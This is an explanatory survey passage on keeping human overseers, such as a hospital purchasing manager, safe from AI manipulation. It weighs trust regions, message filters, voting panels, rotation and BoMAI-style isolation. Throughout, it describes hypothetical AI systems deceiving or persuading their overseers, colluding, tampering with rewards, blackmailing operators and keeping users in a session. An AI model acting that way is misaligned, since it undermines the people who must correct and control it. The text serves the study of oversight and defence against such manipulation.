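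One reader objected that "harm" depends on human values, which are far too complicated for a mathematical guarantee. Wyeth replied that the theorems would only have to show that advice doesn't harm the person on average, whatever her values are, so they wouldn't need to describe those values. This works for the gamble, but most of Dana's questions are harder to formalize. For example, nobody can prove that a supplier will survive for ten years. Wyeth hopes to extend the method to less rigorous arguments, but most of the mathematics needed for that doesn't exist yet.

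Byrnes also objected that the plan uses a series of increasingly intelligent AI systems, which might all share a bad goal and work together to corrupt the person. Wyeth thought this very unlikely because developers would train them separately, and he wouldn't let them send messages directly to one another. Even so, he estimated a 25% chance of catastrophic failure if everyone carried out the plan correctly.

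### Accepting only moderate advice

When nobody can settle a question by proof, a person needs a rule for how far to trust an answer. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) look for the rule with the best worst-case result. In their model, the AI reports its honest estimate with a known probability α. Otherwise, it may report anything, and the person prepares for the report that would hurt her most.

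The best rule provably uses a "trust region". The person takes any report inside the region at face value. If a report falls outside it, she acts as if the AI had sent the closest report inside, where "closest" depends on how bad her mistakes would be.

Suppose Dana wants to know the probability that a supplier will deliver late. Honest estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, and her loss is the square of her error. If she is 90% sure that the AI is honest, Dworczak and Smolin's equations give a trust region from about 24% to 76%, so she treats a report of 95% as 76%. If she is 99% sure, the region extends from 8% to 92%. If she is 50% sure or less, she should ignore the AI.

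The rule is usually all-or-nothing if she has only two options and no information of her own. Suppose a contract is equally likely to gain $3 million or lose $1 million, and the AI knows which. Signing without advice gains her $1 million on average. Following the AI gains her an average of $1.5 million if it is honest and loses her an average of $0.5 million if it always gives the worst advice. Following it is therefore better only if α, the probability that it is honest, is above 75%.

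Much less trust can be enough when there are many possible answers. Suppose a shortage has ten equally likely causes, and an honest AI knows the right one. The AI's report can be useful whenever α is above 10%, because a dishonest AI has to divide its lies among nine wrong causes.

The trust region limits how far a single report can push a decision, even if Dana knows nothing about what the AI wants. But the model assumes that α is known and that the AI can't change it. If months of friendly conversation raised Dana's trust from 60% to 99%, her trust region would expand from 45–55% to 8–92%, and the AI would have far more influence over her even if she applied the rule perfectly.

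### Filtering suspicious messages

Dai and Christiano discussed how a person's AI assistant might protect them from manipulative messages. Dai suggested that the assistant could model what the sender would say if nobody had corrupted them, and flag anything unusual by comparison. A hospital could use such a filter on Dana's instructions to its purchasing system. If she suddenly demanded that all orders go to one supplier, the filter would alert somebody.

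False alarms would be common. If one instruction in 1,000 comes from a corrupted advisor, and the filter flags 90% of those and 2% of the honest ones, about 96% of its warnings would be false.

Dai's own objection was that people also change their minds for good reasons. Someone who reached an unexpected moral conclusion might avoid mentioning it because other people's filters would treat them as compromised. The filters' models would then shape moral progress more than people's own thinking would. Mistakes in the models could also become permanent, because people could no longer tell honest attempts to correct them from attacks.

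Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effects. If an attacker's AI can predict that a message will push someone toward a false belief, an equally capable defender should be able to predict that too. After several such messages, the defender would notice that the errors all pointed in the same direction. But the defender can't see the harmless messages that the attacker considered and rejected, so it may struggle to tell manipulation from a good argument. Dai was especially worried about philosophical questions, where neither the person nor their assistant may be able to recognize the error.

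### Where legitimate influence ends

Useful advice has to change people's minds, so a system that never influences Dana can't help her much. Carroll and colleagues argued in 2024 that the mathematics alone may not distinguish good influence from bad. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist seems clearly wrong, but the same numbers could also describe someone who hates piano practice until he learns to play well.

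It is also unclear whether a person's earlier or later self should decide. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Dana might similarly tell the purchasing system never to let her sign a contract on the day she first sees it, then cancel the rule six months later. She may have learned that the rule was too strict, or a supplier may have persuaded her to drop it.

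Christiano suggested measuring how far a message moves someone away from the conclusion they would reach through ideal deliberation, but he acknowledged that nobody has defined ideal deliberation. Requiring accuracy isn't enough, since the charts in the leading-question example could all be accurate. A better test might be whether the system would have sent the charts if they had no effect on Dana's answer, which is roughly how a path-specific objective works. But this test would also block a warning about a contaminated drug, because the warning is useful only if it changes what she believes.

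The hospital could let the system influence Dana's factual beliefs but not her priorities. This would allow the warning, but also slanted briefings, which mislead her about facts. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models could let people express preferences about how they themselves change. Dana could then approve safety warnings in advance and refuse any attempt to change her priorities. Her permission would be most reliable if she gave it before she started using the system, but that is also when she would know least about the kinds of influence to expect.

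## Several advisors, rotation and isolation

Even with limits on the system's influence, the hospital still depends on Dana alone. It could replace her with a panel, change advisors every few weeks, or isolate the advisor while she works. Researchers have hardly tested these arrangements against an AI system that influences its advisors. The arguments for panels are mostly mathematical, and those for rotation and isolation draw on the examples of auditors and juries, who have to resist influence from other people rather than an AI.

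### Voting rules for a panel

Suppose five managers vote on every doubtful order, and each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupted. For simplicity, honest managers always judge correctly and corrupted ones always vote the wrong way. A corrupted majority takes at least three of the five, so its probability is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086.

That is less than a tenth of the risk with a single advisor. If there is also a 5% chance that one argument works on all five, the probability rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 0.058. Nearly all of that comes from the shared weakness, so hiring more managers can't bring it below 0.05.

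The hospital could also require unanimous approval, which gives every manager a veto. Or it could keep majority rule but give a veto to one of the five, such as the chief pharmacist.

| Rule | Bad order goes through | Corrupted managers block a good order | Bad order goes through, with a 5% chance of a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.86% | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| Majority, plus one manager with a veto | 0.52% | 10.3% | 5.5% |
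| Unanimity (everyone has a veto) | 0.001% | 41% | 5.0% |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates the risk from managers being corrupted independently, but it lets one corrupted manager block any purchase. She could refuse to approve an antivenom until the others accepted her favorite glove supplier. If good and bad proposals are equally common and the managers share no weakness, unanimity beats majority rule only when approving a bad order does at least 47 times as much harm as blocking a good one. A ten-year contract might meet that condition, but an order for gloves would not. If the same argument can persuade every manager, the choice of rule makes little difference to how many bad orders get through.

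### What the jury theorem assumes

Real managers also make honest mistakes, which a majority vote can reduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. If voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the reliability of a majority vote rises toward certainty as the group grows. Five managers who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time, and 101 such managers produce one about 98% of the time.

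The same mathematics makes a majority vote less accurate than a single member when the members are usually wrong. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, people approved 41% of a model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterward. If five such readers voted independently, a majority would have approved about 33% of the wrong answers before the training and 76% after it. A panel would therefore have caught more errors than a single reader before the training, but fewer once the training had made the model more persuasive.

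Adding weaker members can also make a group less accurate. If Dana is right 90% of the time and four less experienced colleagues are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote of all five is right only 79% of the time. The hospital would do better to listen to Dana alone, as long as nobody has corrupted her.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Secret ballots keep managers from copying each other's votes, but their votes will still be correlated if they all read the same briefing. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is normal in courtrooms and many expert panels. Jurors learn about the defendant's guilt only through shared evidence, which may mislead all of them.

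Suppose 90% of the purchasing system's briefings are honest and the rest are slanted. A manager is right 80% of the time after reading an honest briefing and 20% of the time after reading a slanted one. Overall, one manager is then right 74% of the time, and a majority of five is right 85% of the time. Adding more managers never raises the figure above 90%, because a large panel that reads a slanted briefing is almost certain to be wrong.

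The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem with this kind of limit as more realistic than Condorcet's. The limit rises if members gather their own evidence. One manager could phone the supplier's other customers while a second reads its accounts and a third visits the warehouse. This would probably protect the hospital better than having all three study the system's summary, though a supplier who had prepared for such checks could still fool them all.

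### Managers who lie to each other

Computer engineers have a related theory for machines that fail in arbitrary ways. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine generals around a city who have to agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors who send different messages to different people. With ordinary spoken messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. A group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f traitors, or four members for one traitor and seven for two.

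A group of three can't reliably handle even one traitor. Suppose Dana tells Omar she approves an order, and Priya tells him Dana told her the opposite. Either Dana is giving different answers to different people or Priya is lying about what she heard, and Omar can't tell which. A fourth manager's report would give him another account to compare.

By this standard, a panel of five can withstand only one corrupted member. If each member has a 10% risk of being corrupted, the chance that two or more are corrupted is 8.1%, compared with 0.86% for a majority. The voting example assumed an honest count. If a trustworthy secretary collects the ballots and reads them all aloud, a panel of five managers can withstand two corrupted members. Signatures that nobody can forge also relax the two-thirds requirement. But if the purchasing system collects the votes, it can tell each manager that the other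 four have already approved.

The theorem guarantees that the loyal members agree, but not that they are right. If they all start with the same false belief about a supplier, they can follow the procedure perfectly and agree on a bad order. The number f is also an assumption. Engineers justify it by running machines whose failures should be independent, for example in separate buildings with separate power supplies. It is much harder to know how many managers a single argument could persuade, because they may have trained at the same school, read the same journals and used the same AI system for years.

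### Managers who talk to each other

Discussion makes votes more alike, but it can also improve them, because managers share evidence and point out each other's mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that deliberation usually improves judgment, though it can also spread misleading evidence or give a bad opinion leader more influence. If an AI system is trying to influence the panel, the effect of discussion depends on whether corrections spread among the managers more easily than corruption does.

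Discussion can raise or lower the risk for the earlier panel of five managers, each with a 10% risk of corruption. If every corrupted manager has a 20% chance of winning over each honest one during one discussion, the probability of a corrupted majority rises from 0.86% to about 12%, which is worse than the 10% risk with a single advisor. If instead each corrupted manager has a 50% chance of recovering her judgment during the discussion and nobody else is won over, the probability falls to about 0.12%. Nobody has measured these rates for people who work with an AI system, and they probably depend on the subject. Colleagues can easily correct a wrong price, but they may struggle with a subtle argument about which patients should come first.

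A respected member can make the rest of a panel nearly redundant. Suppose Dana leads a large panel on which everyone is right 80% of the time, but each colleague copies her with probability c. When Dana is wrong, a colleague is right only by not copying her and judging correctly, which happens with probability (1 − c) × 0.8. If c is above 37.5%, this is less than half, so the majority of a large panel will almost always be wrong when Dana is, and the system has to mislead only her.

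Managers could reduce this problem by writing down their votes before they talk. The hospital would keep the votes from before and after the discussion, and could see how often Dana's opinion changed the others'. Members of bigger panels may also feel less responsible for the result and put less effort into it. For example, a manager who expects four colleagues to read page forty may not read it herself.

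A vote may also not reflect what the voter believes. Suppose one of five managers on a panel thinks an order is dangerous but reasons that her vote matters only if the other four are split evenly. Two competent colleagues would then consider the order safe, so she decides she is too pessimistic and approves it. If everyone reasons this way, the panel can approve an order that all five consider dangerous, and a system that learns from their votes will learn a view none of them holds. Theorists disagree about how often people vote like this, and many voters probably just want to vote for what they believe.

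### Replacing the advisor every few weeks

Suppose an advisor has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted each week she works with the system, and stays corrupted until she leaves. If she serves for a year, the chance that she becomes corrupted is 1 − 0.99^52, or 41%. If she serves for four weeks, it is 4%.

But a hospital that uses thirteen advisors in turn still has a 41% chance that at least one of them becomes corrupted during the year. Rotation shortens the time that corruption lasts. A single advisor would be corrupted for an average of 11.7 weeks of the year, counting the week in which it happens. With four-week terms, the average total across all thirteen advisors is 1.3 weeks. This is a large improvement if the damage builds up through slightly overpriced orders, but a much smaller one if a corrupted advisor needs only a day to sign a ten-year contract.

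Rotation works better against influence that takes time. If slanted briefings take eight weeks to change anyone's mind, a four-week term is too short for them to work. A long break may also let earlier influence fade, as most of it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion trials. Rotation works worse against a trick that succeeds immediately on a few people. If one of the thirteen managers is certain to fall for it, a hospital that picks one manager at random for the whole year has a 1 in 13 chance of picking her, while one that rotates through all thirteen is sure to reach her.

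Shorter terms can also weaken the system's incentive to influence its advisors. The system lost 1 unit by asking the leading question about budgets, then gained 2.6 a month. If a new manager arrived every month and the system had to persuade each one, it would still make a net gain of 1.6 a month. If managers changed weekly, it would lose 1 each time to gain about 0.6, so the leading question would no longer be worthwhile. But a manager who stayed only a week would have little time to learn the job.

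The main drawback of rotation is inexperience. If managers get 10% of difficult orders wrong in their first month and 5% after that, monthly rotation doubles the ordinary error rate. New managers also have to learn the job from somebody. If the hospital's purchasing system writes the handover notes, it can give each of them the same slanted picture, and rotation won't remove its influence.

Financial auditing has long faced the same trade-off, because a new auditor has less loyalty to the client but also knows less about its business. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a public company must step down after five years, although the audit firm can stay. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change firms after ten years, with some extensions. Researchers still disagree about whether forced changes improve audits.

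An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives clearer evidence about a related safeguard. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution much more truthfully. The experiment changed several things at once and didn't test rotation by itself, but it suggests that the hospital shouldn't let the purchasing system choose which manager sees which order, because the system could then send each doubtful proposal to the person most likely to approve it.

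Auditors mostly face pressure from money and personal relationships. An AI system that can persuade a stranger in ten minutes needs neither, so rotation may be less effective for advisors than experience with auditors suggests.

### An operator in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent designed to work with a person in isolation. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

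The agent maximizes only the reward for the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator after she leaves the room, and by then all the rewards for that episode are final. Gaining money or power outside would therefore not increase its reward. An ordinary reward-seeking agent might try to take control of whatever provides its reward, and the room is meant to remove the incentive to do so.

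BoMAI also delegates some episodes to a second person, the mentor, who then chooses all its actions. The probability of delegating is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn from the episode, and it shrinks toward zero over time. Cohen and colleagues proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, if the true world and the mentor's true policy are among its hypotheses.

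The room alone doesn't guarantee safety, because the agent has to learn how its rewards work. It might believe that its reward is whatever number is in the computer's memory. It might also believe that it could trick the operator into having someone change that number after she leaves. If nobody has tampered with the memory before, these beliefs fit the evidence as well as the correct account does.

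The solution is a prior that penalizes hypotheses for the memory they need to predict events within an episode. In the simplest version, each extra cell of memory multiplies a hypothesis's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a hypothesis that needs ten extra cells starts with a ten-billionth of the weight it would otherwise have. A hypothesis in which the outside world affects the current reward should need extra memory to track that world. If every sufficiently accurate hypothesis of that kind does need extra memory, the probability that the agent eventually stops planning with them approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

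The theorem covers only the long run, and nobody could build the agent as described, since it would have to simulate the whole world many times. Existing AI systems provide some preliminary support for the memory assumption. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked at small networks that had done well on ten standard control tasks and found that larger tasks generally went with wider networks. The comparison provides little evidence about people in sealed rooms, and they don't claim that it is conclusive.

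### Influence inside the room

The room doesn't protect the operator from the agent. The agent's only objective is the rewards she gives it, so it can still benefit from changing what she thinks before the door opens. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only as far as the operator can recognize correctness. They included a person so that the agent could do tasks no program can score, and they write that this "is not a safety measure".

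They think people can fix deception in the room by trial and error, because the agent has no reason to cause a catastrophe outside. If an answer turned out to be wrong, a better-informed team could go in and ask for the best argument against the next one. They also consider blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. The agent could act outside only through her, so she could defeat the threat by doing nothing once she left.

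One of Wei Dai's objections in the discussion of Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) concerned a patient who asks the agent whether her symptoms need emergency treatment. Even if they do, the agent has an incentive to say no, because otherwise she will leave and it will get no more reward. The rule that makes the outside world irrelevant to the agent also gives it a reason to keep people in the room.

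Dai also worried that an agent might persuade the operator of a view of the world in which it deserves the highest reward, and that she might spread that view after leaving, even though the agent would gain nothing from its spread. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that hypnosis or something similar would be the agent's best strategy if the episodes and answers were long enough. Cohen replied that a side effect nobody had optimized for was unlikely to be catastrophic. Dai answered that adjusting the design after each failure would give the agent more chances to hit on a dangerous form of persuasion.

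Even if Cohen is right about catastrophes, a purchasing manager could leave the room convinced that safety checks are a waste of money and act on it the same afternoon.

Cohen suggested dividing the room in two. A second operator would watch the first for signs of hypnosis and could do nothing except end the episode. This would help against obvious manipulation, but an operator who has accepted a bad argument may look normal.

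The 2021 paper adds two variants. In one, two agents argue opposite sides in the same sealed room, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the agent tries to improve the operator's predictions. At the end of an episode, she states how likely she thinks an event is, and the agent's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what turns out to happen. If she says 90%, the score is about −0.1 if the event happens and −2.3 if it doesn't. The agent therefore has an incentive to inform the operator well rather than merely impress her.

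This is a better objective for Dana's system than her approval, at least for questions that events will eventually settle. It doesn't protect her priorities, because a manager can predict deliveries perfectly and still neglect the patients who need them. Cohen and colleagues also point out that without the sealed room, the agent would have a reason to replace the operator with something better at prediction.

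### Juries and idealized humans

Judges sometimes sequester juries to keep outsiders from influencing them, whereas BoMAI's room mainly removes the agent's reason to influence outsiders. Sequestering Dana would stop a supplier from taking her to dinner, but it would also stop her from phoning another hospital to check the system's claims. Jurors hear lawyers for both sides and instructions from a judge, while an operator alone with one AI system hears only that system.

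Long isolation is also hard on people. The jury in O. J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial spent about nine months in a hotel under guard, and the judge dismissed ten jurors for various reasons before the verdict. That case was extreme and doesn't show that isolation worsened the remaining jurors' judgment. Judges don't sequester juries at random, so there is little good evidence on whether the practice improves verdicts.

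Dai has proposed isolating an imagined advisor instead of a real one. The AI system's ultimate goal would be defined by what idealized humans would conclude after long reflection. Each might be a detailed computer simulation of a person's brain, living with others in a safe and familiar virtual setting where no powerful system could manipulate them. Computing their conclusions would be infeasible at first, so the designers would tell the system that learning from real people is a useful step toward them. If those people later became corrupted, the system might by then be capable enough to stop relying on them and work out the goal directly.

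Dana's answers would then be evidence about a fixed goal, which removes the system's motive for asking her leading questions. Rohin Shah at first objected that people facing a situation would judge it better than idealized people reasoning from far away. Christiano replied that the idealized people could choose to have whatever experiences they thought they needed, and Shah accepted this. But Christiano agreed that idealization could change people in unwanted ways. For example, they might work out that they were probably in a simulation and behave differently.

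A system with a mistaken model of the idealized Dana could also dismiss the real Dana's sound objections as signs of corruption, a weakness the proposal shares with Dai's message filters. Nobody can simulate a human brain in this way yet, so the idea remains theoretical.

### Combining the arrangements

Combining a panel with rotation works much better than using either alone. Suppose five managers each have an independent 1% weekly risk of corruption. If all five serve for a year, each has a 41% chance of being corrupted by the end, and the chance of a corrupted majority is 33%. If a new panel takes over every four weeks, three members are rarely corrupted before their panel is replaced, and the chance that any of the thirteen panels has a corrupted majority is about 0.7%.

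Rotation doesn't protect against weaknesses that all the managers share. If the system has a 0.1% chance each week of finding an argument that works on everybody, the chance over a year is 5% under either arrangement, and the total risk for the rotating panels is 5.8%. The hospital would also need 65 managers a year if nobody served twice. It would probably have to borrow them from other hospitals, where many would have worked with the same AI system.

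Other combinations conflict more directly. Keeping managers in separate rooms prevents a bad argument from spreading among them, but it also prevents them from correcting one another. Rotation brings in people who are new to the job, while Dai's idealized advisor is supposed to stay in a familiar setting. More rotation also leaves fewer unexposed people to serve as a baseline. Under a unanimity rule, each new panel adds five people who could misuse a veto.

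A hospital could avoid some of these conflicts by having its managers vote twice on each order. The managers would first investigate the order separately, free to phone anyone, and record their votes before seeing the system's proposal. They would then read the proposal, discuss it and vote again. The second vote would decide the order, but the system would learn only from the first. Like Christiano's plan to hide Arthur's proposal from Hugh, this would keep that day's proposal from influencing the training data, but earlier proposals could still influence it.
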